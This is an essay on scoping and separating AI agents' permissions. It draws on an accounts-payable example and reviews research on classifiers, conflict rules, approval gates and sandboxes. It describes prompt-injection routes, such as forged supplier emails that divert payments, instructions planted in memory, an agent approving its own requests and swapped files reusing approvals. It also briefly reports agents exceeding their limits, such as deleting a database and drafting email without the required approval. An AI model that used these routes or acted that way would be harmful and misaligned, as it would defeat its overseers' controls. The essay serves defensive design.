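Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes granting an agent only the permissions that pass three checks. A role ceiling limits which permissions an agent working for a given department may hold. A text classifier predicts from the task description which permissions the task needs. A policy filter then removes forbidden combinations. The agent takes no part in these checks, so it cannot argue for more access, but an attacker who can alter the task description can mislead the classifier.

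To test the idea, Noyan had a language model write 600 requests from staff in six departments of an invented software company. In a separate run, the model labelled each request with the minimum permissions it needed from a list of 15, such as reading the database or sending external email. One expert then relabelled 60 of the requests without seeing the model's labels. The expert and the model agreed on 97% of individual decisions, but they differed on at least one permission in 20 of the 60 requests. After rechecking these 20, the expert attributed ten of the disagreements to human error and eight to model error, and judged two ambiguous. It is hard to say exactly which permissions a task needs, even with a written request and no deadline.

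A later paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026), trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100. The paper compared this model with Claude Haiku 4.5, given six worked examples, and with a simple classifier based on word frequencies.

| Classifier | Tasks with a needed permission withheld | Tasks with an unneeded permission granted |
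|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 43% | 33% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% | 42% |
| RoBERTa-large | 21% | 23% |

Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for deployment. The classifier should withhold a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks, and its average precision, the share of granted permissions that the task needed, should be at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. The strictest setting for RoBERTa raised precision to 0.941 but withheld a needed permission in 27% of tasks. The loosest setting reduced that figure to 16% but granted an unneeded permission in 41% of tasks.

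Noyan reports that the role ceiling alone removes 27.9% of the risk-weighted permissions, while the ceiling and classifier together remove 84.4%. On average, an agent keeps 11.45 of the 15 permissions under the ceiling alone and 2.39 with the classifier added. Both reductions look larger because the comparison starts from an agent that holds all 15. The measure also counts wrongly withheld permissions as gains, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. In the combined system, 23% of tasks lacked a permission they needed. The policy filter made no difference because no forbidden combination got past the classifier. All the requests were harmless, so the test covers ordinary work but not attacks.

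About a third of the remaining risk-weighted excess came from one permission, reading the database. This permission covers both a table of public prices and the payroll, so a classifier cannot grant access to one without the other. Noyan concludes that finer permissions would now help more than a better classifier. In a trial calculation, he replaced the model's decision on external email with a fixed list, which raised precision from 0.915 to 0.940 and reduced the share of tasks missing a permission from 21% to 18%.

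### Can anyone predict what an open-ended task needs?

A request to pay approved invoices more or less describes the work, but a request to "find out why Hargreaves has not been paid" does not. The agent might have to check an invoice, the vendor record and then the bank statement before anyone knows whether the remedy requires I, V or P. Noyan gives the example of an agent debugging a production fault, which reads a ticket, then finds that it needs the source code, and then has to run that code to reproduce the fault. A company that grants only what the request mentions will interrupt the work, but granting everything the agent might need amounts to giving it the whole role again.

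The company also cannot simply ask a model which permissions a task needs. According to Zabolotnii's summary, *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan et al., 2026) found that frontier models omitted permissions that the work required and also granted unused or sensitive ones. A stricter or looser setting cannot fix both errors, because reducing one increases the other, as happened with Noyan's classifier.

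A payment run is much the same every week, so the permissions it needs can be measured rather than predicted. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this for coding agents in *Aletheia*. They remove one permission at a time, run the task again in a restricted environment, and mark the permission as unnecessary if the result still passes its tests. An accounts-payable office could try the same on a copy of its systems, but it would learn only about the cases it ran. A rare refund might need a permission that ordinary payments don't. Some permissions can be withheld even when the task is open-ended. Noyan points out that an agent debugging code can usually do without permission to post messages to colleagues.

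For the rest, the usual approach is to add permissions during the task rather than try to grant exactly the right ones at the start. The MCP specification recommends beginning with minimal scopes and requesting more as needed.

### Requests for more, and grants that expire

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. But if most were reasonable, a malicious request would arrive among many that should be approved. Letting a model decide instead saves people time, but the model also makes mistakes. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's automatic classifier missed 17%, or about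 nine, of a curated set of 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

An approved request can also leave an agent with a temporary permission after the work that justified it has ended, which *Lingering Authority* (2026) calls lingering authority. In the paper's example, an agent changing a timeout setting needs a second source file for one step. The paper's gate, PORTICO, grants access for that step and then revokes it, whereas a fixed list of allowed files would leave the second file open for the whole run. *CreepScope* (2026) makes the general point that a system can authorise every call correctly and still fail to maintain least privilege over the life of a task. For example, each of Friday's three payments may be proper even though the agent still holds P at five o'clock.

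Short-lived credentials limit the damage if one leaks. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding* recommends that a separate service issue a fresh credential for each operation, so that agents hold no long-lived secrets that could leak through logs. If PocketOS had worked this way, the token the agent found on disk would probably have expired.

Parkinson and colleagues combine expiry with a price. Under what they call elastic least privilege, an agent always holds a small baseline of permissions. It can request more within an envelope that its owner sets, but never a combination that the organisation forbids. Each extra permission is a lease, which ends automatically and draws on a budget that refills over time. The cost per minute is

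ρ = *s* · Σ *h·w*,

where the sum runs over the extra permissions the agent holds. The weight *w* reflects power, with suggested values of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises if the agent has made many recent requests. The multiplier *s* rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. If the organisation forbids an agent to combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change or send things outside, then *s* is 1.5 with one of the three present and 3 with two, and the system refuses the third at any price.

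In their worked example, an agent repairs a failing build. It reads the code for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute, adds write access for another six minutes at a combined 14 units a minute, and then gives up both permissions, for a total of 93 units. Requesting both at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would have cost 240 units. The agent sees the prices before it acts, so it can choose the cheaper option.

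It is unknown whether language models would do this. The example comes from a short simulation whose parameters Parkinson and colleagues chose to make the scheme's behaviour visible, and they present the idea as a research agenda. However the model behaves, the extra authority an agent holds over any period, weighted by its power and multiplied by the time it is held, would not exceed the budget the agent started with plus refills and whatever the owner adds, though a short delay in revoking access could push it slightly over.

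The guarantee holds only if every route by which the agent can act passes through the component that issues the leases. A forgotten token on disk would bypass that component. The guarantee also limits exposure rather than harm. Releasing a fraudulent payment takes about a second, which at 12 units a minute uses a fifth of a unit. Parkinson and colleagues would therefore forbid permissions whose misuse nobody can undo, or require approval for each use. P is surely one of these permissions, so for accounts payable the budget would mostly govern access to read and edit records.

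### Permissions that users set

Another approach is to let users decide what an agent may do. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed systems in which users can set or influence an agent's permissions. Twelve require little effort from users, for example by accepting rules in plain language or by predicting them from the request. Eleven state rules in a formal language, and twelve enforce rules deterministically. None of the 21 does all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it, and one of these, MiniScope, allows this only between sessions.

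Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Most repeatedly asked the user or handed the decision to a model that the user could not always control. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the tool was set to "Needs approval". They found no way within Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, to withdraw access to a folder once a session had it. OpenAI's Codex had an explicit setting for automatic review, off by default, but it applied to every tool at once. These products change quickly, and Michael and Roesner could see only their outward behaviour.

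User-set permissions suit someone's own mailbox better than a company's bank account. The treasury clerk should be able to give the agent fewer permissions than she holds, but she should not decide whether it can change vendor records. Progent provides for this with general policies that an organisation writes once and that take priority over the rules for each task. A call that the general policy explicitly forbids stays forbidden, but a call it does not mention passes to the task's rules, which may allow it. The combined policy can therefore allow more than the general one, although Shi and colleagues state that it never can. An administrator who wants to stop the agent from changing vendor records has to write `forbid change_vendor`, and cannot just leave the tool off the list of permitted ones.

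### When the task needs both V and P

Suppose the finance director, who holds every permission, tells the agent to pay this week's approved invoices and update the details of any supplier that has written to say it changed banks. The agent now needs permission to change supplier details, permission to pay invoices, and access to incoming email. Even if the company limited the first permission to one supplier and the second to one invoice, and both to five minutes, a forged email could still cause the agent to divert the payment.

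Least privilege permits both grants, as it did for the bookkeeper in the two-person office. Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot stop attacks that stay within the privileges the task needs. Dividing the work between two agents may not help either, because permissions spread across several agents can combine, a problem *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines. To block the diversion, the company needs a rule that whoever changes a supplier's account number may not also release the next payment to that supplier, even when the task calls for both.

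## Which permissions should one agent never hold together?

A rule against changing a supplier's bank details (V) and then paying that supplier (P) covers one pair of permissions. The five accounts-payable permissions form ten pairs, and the example office declares four of them conflicts: V–P, I–A, A–P and P–R.

| Pair | Conflict | What one principal could do with both |
|---|---|---|
| V–P | Yes | Redirect a genuine payment by changing the account number, paying, and changing the number back |
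| I–A | Yes | Enter a bill for goods that never arrived and approve it, or approve its own typing error |
| A–P | Yes | Approve and pay a bill the company does not owe, such as a second copy of one it has already paid |
| P–R | Yes | Pay the wrong account or amount, then mark the bank statement as matched |
| V–I | No | Invent a supplier and enter its bills, which someone else must approve and pay |
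| V–A | No | Invent a supplier and approve its bills, which someone else must enter and pay |
| V–R | No | Change an account number and ignore the result at reconciliation, though someone else must pay |
| I–P | No | Enter a false bill and pay it, if someone else approves it |
| I–R | No | Enter a false bill and ignore it at reconciliation, if someone else approves and pays it |
| A–R | No | Approve a false bill and ignore it at reconciliation, if someone else enters and pays it |

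Choosing these four is a judgement. A principal with I and A also needs someone else to release the payment. But the payment clerk usually relies on the approval without looking at the bill again, so I–A removes the only check on whether the bill is genuine. V–A is borderline. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, argues that a supervisor who created an account should not approve checks for it. By the same reasoning, nobody should approve bills from a supplier they set up.

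With an agent, errors may be a more common problem than fraud. Suppose an agent misreads $1,250.00 on a scanned bill as $125,000. If it also has permission to approve payments, it may well approve that figure, because the same model is judging the same text.

### Four kinds of conflict rule

*Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) classifies the conflict rules then in use. Its definitions were written for people in roles, but they also work for agents and permissions.

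A static rule forbids any principal from ever holding both permissions. The office might apply one to P–R, so that no agent able to release payments can ever reconcile the bank statement. Software can enforce a static rule when someone requests access. Okta's identity-management software lets a company list entitlements that no user may combine and block requests that would combine them. Simon and Zurko consider static rules too rigid for most organisations, because people often have good reasons to act in both roles.

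Under a dynamic rule, a principal may hold both permissions but may not have both active at once. An agent might hold I and A, with only I active in a morning session for entering invoices and only A active in an afternoon session for approving them. A forged email that the agent reads in the morning cannot make it approve anything in that session, but in the afternoon it can approve the invoices it entered that morning. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, 2007) argues that dynamic rules of this kind serve least privilege and do not enforce separation of duties, because a user can do half the task in one session and the rest in another.

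An object-based rule applies to each item separately. In *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*, Nash and Poland would let a user perform an operation on an item only if the user has permission for that kind of operation and has performed no other operation on that item. An agent that entered invoice 4471 could approve invoice 4475 but not 4471. Nash and Poland report that in real purchasing departments, an idle purchasing officer will help enter a backlog of invoices but never verifies one he entered himself.

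The system has to remember who did what to each invoice. Sandhu (1988), in *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties*, proposed attaching to each object an expression that constrains the operations on it and turns into a history as people carry them out. In a simplified form, the expression for invoice 4471 might begin like this:

```
enter     by any invoice clerk
approve   by any budget holder
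release   by any payments clerk
```

After two steps it would contain two names:

```
enter     by ap-agent
approve   by D. Okafor
release   by any payments clerk
```

All the names must differ, so the system would refuse if `ap-agent` tried to release the payment.

Object-based rules do not prevent the theft that V and P allow. Changing an account number acts on the vendor record, while releasing a payment acts on the invoice, so the thief never acts twice on the same object. A history-based rule can prevent the theft because it can apply to related objects together. Simon and Zurko define such a rule as one under which a principal may hold every permission that a task needs but may not perform all of the task's actions on the same target or collection of targets. Their authorisation toolkit, Adage, has the conditions `HasDone` and `NeverDid`, which check whether someone has already performed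 a given action. With similar conditions, the office could allow an agent to release a payment only if somebody has approved the invoice and the agent itself has not changed the supplier's account number since the last payment.

A history-based rule can also permit harmless combinations that an object-based rule forbids, such as letting the agent that entered an invoice correct its due date. But it needs a complete record of past actions. Simon and Zurko describe a three-dimensional table of principals, actions and targets, in which each mark shows that a principal has performed an action on a target. If vendor changes are in one system and payments in another, the gate must read both logs, and the agent must not be able to edit either.

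### What counts as a session for an agent?

A clerk's session runs from signing in to signing out, but an agent's session could be a conversation, a task, the lifetime of a token or the time a process runs. A dynamic rule can have different effects under each definition.

Lasting memory weakens all of these definitions. *ASTELD* (2026) examines OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and describes how an attacker can use a web page or email to get the agent to write an instruction into its own memory files, where it survives a restart. In accounts payable, an agent without P might read a forged email on Monday and note that Hargreaves has a new bank account. On Tuesday, in a session with P, it reads the note as part of its own records. The email then influences the payment, even though no session combined untrusted email with P. Confidential material can also persist. *Securing LLM Agents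 Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that an agent may read outside text in a context that already contains sensitive information from earlier work.

Even if each of forty copies of an agent may have only I or A active, one copy can enter an invoice and another can approve it a second later. Simon and Zurko dealt with a similar problem, a person with several logins, by grouping all of that person's logins into one "actor" and applying the rule to the actor. They admit that the system may not find every login, so administrators have to make sure by other means that none is missing. Copies of an agent should probably count as one actor too.

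Conflict rules should treat a session as lasting as long as anything the agent read or wrote during it can affect later work. An agent that keeps its memory after the window closes is therefore still in the same session.

### Counting principals instead of pairs

The office may want at least three principals to take part in setting up a supplier, entering its bill, approving the bill and paying it. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri give the general form of such a requirement. For a set of permissions {p₁, …, pₙ} and a number k, with 1 < k ≤ n, no group of fewer than k principals may together hold all n permissions. In symbols, for every choice of k − 1 principals u₁, …, uₖ₋₁,

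perms(u₁) ∪ … ∪ perms(uₖ₋₁) ⊉ {p₁, …, pₙ}.

A static pair rule is the case where n and k are both 2. The office's requirement covers the permissions V, I, A and P, with n = 4 and k = 3.

Pair rules can fail to guarantee this. Suppose agent X holds V and A, and agent Y holds I and P. Neither V–A nor I–P is one of the four declared conflicts, so every pair check passes. Yet X and Y together hold V, I, A and P, and the office wanted at least three principals:

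1. X creates a record for a supplier that does not exist.
2. Y enters a bill from that supplier.
3. X approves the bill.
4. Y pays it.

One forged email that both agents read might prompt all four steps, even if the agents don't conspire. A product that checks one user at a time would not detect the problem, but an object-based rule would stop step 4 because Y had already acted on that invoice.

Li, Tripunitara and Bizri give a similar example, in which a company wants every purchase to involve three people. Its pair rule stops anyone from both ordering goods and authorising payment for them. Alice can confirm deliveries and authorise payments, while Bob can place orders and record invoices. This satisfies the pair rule, but Alice and Bob can complete all four steps without a third person.

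In the accounts-payable example, X and Y divide the four permissions in the only way that two principals can without breaking a pair rule. Whoever holds P cannot hold V or A, so the other principal must hold both. The holder of A cannot hold I, so I goes to the holder of P. Adding either V–A or I–P to the list of conflicts would therefore require a third principal, but adding V–I would not, since neither X nor Y holds both V and I. Sandhu's argument about accounts and checks is a reason to add V–A as a conflict.

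Li, Tripunitara and Bizri recommend treating the minimum number of principals needed to complete a task as the objective, and rules against one principal holding particular pairs of permissions as one means of achieving it. Checking whether the pair rules guarantee that minimum is easy for four permissions but computationally hard in general. A company that records only the pairs can't tell later whether a change of roles has defeated their purpose.

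The counting rule also has a gap, because it considers only who holds which permissions at one moment. In the same paper's example, Bob orders some goods, then loses the permission to order and receives the permission to authorise payments. He can now pay for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. An employee might change jobs like this once in several years, but an agent with short-lived permissions could do so several times an hour. It could hold V for five minutes, give it up, then receive P for the next task. The paper suggests finishing or removing all open work that involves a permission before revoking it, or keeping a history for that work. A company that uses expiring permissions therefore also needs history-based rules.

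### Private data, untrusted text and a channel out

None of the ten pairs covers an agent that is tricked into sending confidential information to a stranger. This danger arises when an agent combines private data, untrusted content and a channel out, which Willison (2025) calls the lethal trifecta in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. He defines untrusted content as any text or images that an attacker could control, and a channel out as any external communication that could carry the data away. He criticises MCP for encouraging users to combine tools from different sources, because no single vendor can then protect them from the combination.

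The trifecta is a conflict rule that lets an agent hold any two of three permissions, but not all three. A list of forbidden pairs would therefore be too strict. Noyan's policy filter applies such a rule by removing external communication from an agent that can read the database.

One of the three items, exposure to untrusted content, depends on who can write to a source as well as on what the agent is permitted to read. An administrator can grant an agent the right to read the invoice mailbox, but anyone can send mail to it. An entitlement map meant to reveal the trifecta must therefore also record which sources outsiders can write to. The channel out may also be hard to spot. Willison describes Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send emails to the user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could contain images that loaded from outside websites when the user opened the message,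 and the requests for those images could carry data out.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which reproduces the main passage and diagram, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session, until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
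- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

If a task needs all three properties, the agent should work under supervision, such as human approval, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*. Meta's example of an agent with all three is Email-Bot, an assistant that reads new messages from various senders, looks through the existing inbox and sends replies.

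The difference matters in accounts payable, where an attacker could steal money with a forged email that makes an agent change an account number and release a payment. Willison's definition doesn't cover this attack because it reveals no data, but Meta's does because V and P let the agent access a sensitive system and change its state.

### Objections to the trifecta and the Rule of Two

Meta's diagram overstates safety by labeling every combination of two properties "Safe". An agent that holds V and P but reads nothing from outsiders has only [B] and [C], so the Rule of Two allows it, yet it can still pay the wrong account by mistake. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so without any attacker. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) similarly argues that even a cooperative agent can stray beyond its assignment if its credential allows it. Meta's rule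 is reasonable for its intended purpose of limiting the worst consequences of prompt injection, but it cannot replace the conflict table.

A practical objection is that many useful agents need all three properties. Bowley, in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, lists invoices as private data and supplier documents as untrusted input, and an accounts-payable agent has to handle both. Willison replies that the channel out is usually the easiest of the three to restrict without making the system much less useful. OpenAI did this in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, which limits network requests that could leak data from ChatGPT. OpenAI's head of security said that users lose some functionality in this mode and that it is not meant for everyone. An accounts-payable agent could do without general web access and send emails only to addresses already in the vendor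 file, although an attacker who controls a supplier's mailbox would still receive any emails sent there.

Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor, objects that asking a person to confirm an agent's actions shifts the burden to the user, which it says is known to fail. Willison reports that Anthropic has since published evidence for this. In a controlled study, 1,053 paid developers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced one permission prompt. Only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic calculates that auto mode, in which software decides whether an action may proceed, would have blocked 89% of these commands. These results favour software over tired reviewers, but Anthropic sells the software, and developers working through a stream of prompts are in a different position from a manager who approves three large payments a week.

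Critics also argue that defences need not be perfect. In September 2025, *The Economist* compared language models to Victorian iron, which was so often substandard that engineers built in redundancy. Willison accepts the comparison for reliability but not for security, where he considers 99% a failing grade because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. If each forged email had an independent 1% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one in a hundred would succeed.

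Anthropic's newer results are the strongest challenge to the view that an agent must lack at least one of the three properties. Trajectory Labs, a firm Anthropic commissioned, tested 72 prompt-injection scenarios, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Even if all 720 attempts had been independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, and repeated attempts at the same scenarios provide less information than independent ones. The result also doesn't show what an attacker could do after studying this defence. Willison wrote in August 2026 that he would love to believe the problem is solved but wants more independent confirmation. He suggests that an attacker could hide a malicious program among a software package's ordinary set-up instructions, and he doubts that auto mode could recognise it there. He still prefers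 to keep dangerous data and tools out of an agent's reach. His position is safer for releasing payments, where one successful attack could be expensive.

### The Chinese Wall

Brewer and Nash described a different kind of conflict rule in 1989, the Chinese Wall, for consultants and analysts who handle confidential files from competing companies. A new analyst may open any company's file. Once she opens one bank's file, she cannot open a competing bank's, but she may still open an oil company's. Jaeger and Tidswell (2001) group this rule with dynamic separation of duties, because both require a principal's rights to change as it acts.

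Unlike the conflict table, which restricts operations, the Chinese Wall restricts access to information based on what has already been read. A company could apply the Rule of Two in a similar way, removing the third property once an agent has used the other two. An agent would begin the day able to read supplier emails, open the vendor file and send email. After reading an email and opening the vendor file, it would lose the ability to send. If it had instead opened the vendor file and sent a message, it would lose access to the mailbox. The company would not have to decide in advance which property to remove, but an agent might be unable to finish a task it was halfway through.

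Brewer and Nash also restricted writing, because an analyst could otherwise copy one bank's secrets into a file that a colleague working for its competitor was allowed to read. A memory file shared by several copies of an agent can leak data in the same way. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* proposes marking sensitive data when the agent reads it and blocking any tool call that would carry marked data to an unauthorised destination. This is less restrictive than closing the channel, but the marks have to survive when the model summarises or rewords the data.

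The analyst cannot forget what she has read, but the office can discard an agent's context and memory after each supplier and start the next task with a clean copy.

### What separation costs

Every split adds a hand-off, which people are slow to complete. If a manager spends two minutes checking each of 200 invoices a week, the checks take nearly seven hours, and an invoice that arrives just after she leaves on Friday waits until Monday. Rules can also be stricter than the work allows. Sandhu notes that an organisation with a few dozen clerks may have hundreds of debits and credits on one account, so requiring a different person for each would paralyse it.

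People break rules that stop them from working. Nash and Poland give the example of a lunch break when the only person present who may approve a payment has already entered the invoice. If the system blocks the payment, staff borrow a password. Nash and Poland suggest letting a second person who may enter invoices take over responsibility for the entry, much as one might cross out a signature and sign again, so that the first person can then approve it. This works only if the second person checks the entry.

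Dividing work between agents may add only seconds of delay, because agents work without breaks and adding another takes few resources. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, supports such divisions. In one arrangement, one agent builds a program that it cannot run, and a second agent receives the exact file and can run it but not alter it. L3M makes some divisions compulsory, such as the rule that an agent may grant permissions to agents it creates but never to itself, and leaves others to the user. Hand-offs between agents should leave out free text, which could carry an injected instruction from one agent to the next.

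A small company may have only two people, or one person and an agent. Two principals can still satisfy all four pair rules if the owner holds V, A and R and the agent holds I and P. The agent can enter a false bill, but the owner has to approve it, and the agent cannot change where the money goes. This arrangement fails the requirement for three principals, and the owner could still invent a supplier and approve its bills. The owner must also approve every invoice, which may be most of the work they hoped to avoid.

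If the owner gives up some of that control, compensating checks become more important. She could let the agent approve bills under $500 from existing suppliers, which breaks two of the pair rules, and review a random sample of those bills each week. She should also phone any supplier whose account number has changed, using the phone number from an old invoice rather than the one in the email announcing the change.

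## How can starting an action be separated from completing it?

A rule that bars an agent from releasing the payments it requests does little if the agent also holds the bank credential. The company has to move that credential to a separate component that pays only what a second principal has approved.

### One payment in five steps

Suppose the company owes Hargreaves $8,200 for invoice 4471, which the department manager has approved. Until now the agent could pay the bill itself, because it held P. The new arrangement splits the work:

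| Step | Who acts | What they hold | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Agent | Read access to approved invoices, and the right to submit payment requests | Reach the bank |
| Check | Gate | The conflict rules, and read access to invoices, vendor records and past payments | Change a request or pay it |
| Approve | Treasury clerk | The right to approve a payment request | Submit or alter a request, or reach the bank |
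| Execute | Executor, a short program with no language model | The bank credential | Choose what to pay |
| Record | Logging service | The ledger of requests, decisions and payments | Change earlier entries |

The agent submits a request with fixed fields for the invoice number, the amount and the account to pay. The gate compares these with the approved invoice and the vendor record, checks that nobody has already paid the invoice, and applies the conflict rules. It then refuses the request, lets it through or holds it for the treasury clerk. The manager's earlier approval (A) established that the company owes the money, while the clerk's confirms that this amount should go to this account today. If the clerk approves, the executor pays and the logging service records the result.

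The record has to connect these steps. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends that the record of each action include the time, the tool and its arguments, the responsible principal, the approval that permitted it and how many times that approval has led to an execution. Each record also contains a hash of the previous one, which is a short string calculated from that record's content. If someone edits or deletes a record, the hash stored in the next one no longer matches.

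### Four requirements for an approval

The gate has to be outside the model, in a separate program that compares two account numbers, because an email can't change how that program compares them. If a company only instructs the agent never to pay without approval, a forged email may lead the model to treat a payment as already approved.

The approval has to cover the exact content that will run. Suppose the clerk approves a payment of $8,200 to an account ending in 3310, and the agent then puts a different account number in the payment file. If the approval refers only to "invoice 4471", it still matches the altered payment. To prevent this, the gate attaches a hash of the full request to the approval, and the executor recalculates the hash just before paying. L3M also ties human approval to a hash. The request must contain the account number itself. If it only refers to "the account on file",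 someone with V can change the vendor record after the approval without altering the hash. The clerk also has to see the fields that the gate hashed, because the agent's summary might describe a different payment.

Each approval must be usable only once. Otherwise, an agent or a thief with a copy of Friday's approval could use it to pay Hargreaves again on Monday.

Finally, the approval must go through a channel that the agent can neither read nor write. If the clerk confirms payments by typing "yes" in a chat window that the agent controls, the agent can type "yes" itself. If she receives a one-time code by email and the agent can read her mailbox, it can enter the code for her. *Context Kubernetes* (Mouzouni, 2026) sets three conditions for approving high-stakes actions such as signing a contract: the channel must be outside the agent's execution environment, the agent must be unable to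 read or write it, and the approver must authenticate with a separate factor, such as an app on her own phone.

Less serious actions need less approval. In Mouzouni's design, an agent may read and draft documents freely, and the user confirms internal messages in the agent's own window. The design bars agents from even requesting a few actions, such as dismissing an employee. It also requires an agent to have fewer permissions than its user, whereas the overlap rule could give an agent all of its user's permissions. In accounts payable, the right to approve payments is an obvious permission to withhold.

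Mouzouni tested the design with a prototype. The one-time code never appeared in any response available to the agent, and the prototype rejected 100 wrong codes as well as expired and reused ones. But the prototype only simulated the separate channel, so the tests don't cover a real phone or company network. Mouzouni also tried five attacks. Ordinary role-based permissions stopped four but let an agent email confidential prices, because its user's role included sending email. The tiered design stopped that attack too, by requiring strong approval before the agent could send the email. Mouzouni wrote both the scenarios and the system, so the results show how the mechanism works but not how often it would help.

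Many companies will rely on the approval features of a commercial platform. Mouzouni checked the published documentation of four platforms (Microsoft Copilot Studio, Salesforce Agentforce, AWS Bedrock and Google Vertex AI) against the three conditions. All four let a person intervene, but none met every condition. Copilot Studio, for example, sends its question by email, but the answer returns as data that later steps of the agent can read. Amazon enforces policy outside the agent's code, but the user's confirmation is sent in the same session as the agent's calls.

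The survey may be too strict about letting an agent read the clerk's answer. An agent gains little from learning afterwards that she approved, unless her answer is also a credential it can reuse. Letting the agent write the answer is far more dangerous. The survey also relies on documentation from early 2026, and nobody has repeated it independently.

### Jing's experiment

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a similar chain for an agent that runs commands on a Windows computer. A planner drafts an action. A policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks a person to decide, and treats no reply as a refusal. An executor runs what the gate has let through, and an auditor reviews the ledger on a schedule. The agent cannot modify the gate, its rules or the ledger.

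The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 forbidden commands disguised to get past the rules, 31 attempts to tamper with or reuse an approval, and 32 cases in which Jing deliberately broke part of the system. Jing ran it on eight variants of the system, which mostly added protections step by step. The main results cover 117 of the disguised commands, because the other five could not have run on any variant.

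| Variant | Disguised commands that succeeded | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution, with no gate | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that examines the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full architecture | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full architecture with operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

These figures assume that the agent approves its own requests. If the gate asked a person about a command, Jing counted the command as a success for the attacker. Some of these attacks would fail if a careful person answered.

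Another variant accepted only structured requests, which put the operation and its target in separate fields. It let through 4 of 18 attacks (22.2%). This variant may be closer to accounts payable, since payment requests are more like structured requests than free-form commands, but 18 attacks are too few to support a firm conclusion.

The last fall, from 30.8% to 7.7%, comes from the sandbox, an operating-system restriction on which files a program can change. Jing isolated this effect by comparing two variants that differed only in the sandbox. The sandbox limits what a dangerous command can do however an attacker words it, while the gate has to recognise the command from its wording. An accounts-payable office could get a similar benefit from a network rule that lets only the executor connect to the bank.

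The sandbox also caused all the refusals of ordinary work. The gate allowed those tasks, but they needed to write to places the sandbox protects. Jing first counted 11 refusals out of 54, then found that five were read-only tasks that the test had wrongly treated as writing, which left six (11.1%). Matching the gate's list of permitted folders to the sandbox's would at least stop the gate from approving work that the sandbox then blocks.

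The 7.7% comes from a model of the sandbox's behaviour. Jing later ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox. Of the 66 whose outcomes could be judged, five (7.6%) had an effect. The two rates agree partly by luck, because none of the five attacks predicted to succeed was among the five that did. One of the five successful attacks was a genuine escape, in which a command deleted a file on a different disk volume. The model was built on the assumption that a sandbox that blocks writes to a location also blocks deletions there.

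There is better evidence that the sandbox helps. Jing ran 88 attacks both with and without it. The sandbox refused 45 attacks that went through without it, and let through none that were refused without it. During the first attempt at this test, two attacks reached the live system and deleted a protected file, which Jing then restored.

#### Asking the model to enforce the rule

Jing also tried giving the rule to three models, all with the same instruction to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model then judged 150 of the cases, five times per case. Of 59 disguised commands, Claude Opus 5 let through 89.8%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 94.9% and GPT-6 Astra 100%.

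These percentages count a request for confirmation as letting the command through, so they don't show that the models ignored the instruction. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, but it asked for confirmation in 32.7% of all its calls, as instructed. The percentages therefore show what happens if the agent can give the confirmation itself. A more straightforward objection to relying on the model is inconsistency, since repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

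The models judged fewer cases than the gate, so 89.8% and 7.7% are not directly comparable, but the gap is wide enough that its direction is probably right. The models did better on ordinary work, failing to carry out at most one of 30 harmless tasks.

#### Checking content and using approvals once

In Jing's first implementation, an approval covered the description of an action but not the file that would run, so an agent could get approval, swap the file and run the new one. When the executor began checking the file's exact bytes just before running it, the number of tampering attempts blocked rose from 19 to 28 out of 31. In a live test of seven such swaps, two of the swapped files deleted a decoy file before the fix, and none ran after it. The byte check made no difference to the disguised commands, because those don't change after approval.

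Approvals were also reusable at first, and the system blocked 77.8% of replays. After approvals became single-use, it blocked all of them. The executor itself now records that it has used an approval, because a separate closing step might fail and leave the approval valid.

Jing found four defects in the implementation, all by running the benchmark rather than by reviewing the design. One defect let an approval be reused, but the test appeared to pass normally until Jing used the same approval twice. Another made the gate seem strict because it rejected two kinds of valid request. A company testing its own payment gate should therefore try to pay a test invoice twice on a copy of the system instead of relying on the design document.

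#### When the ledger loses records

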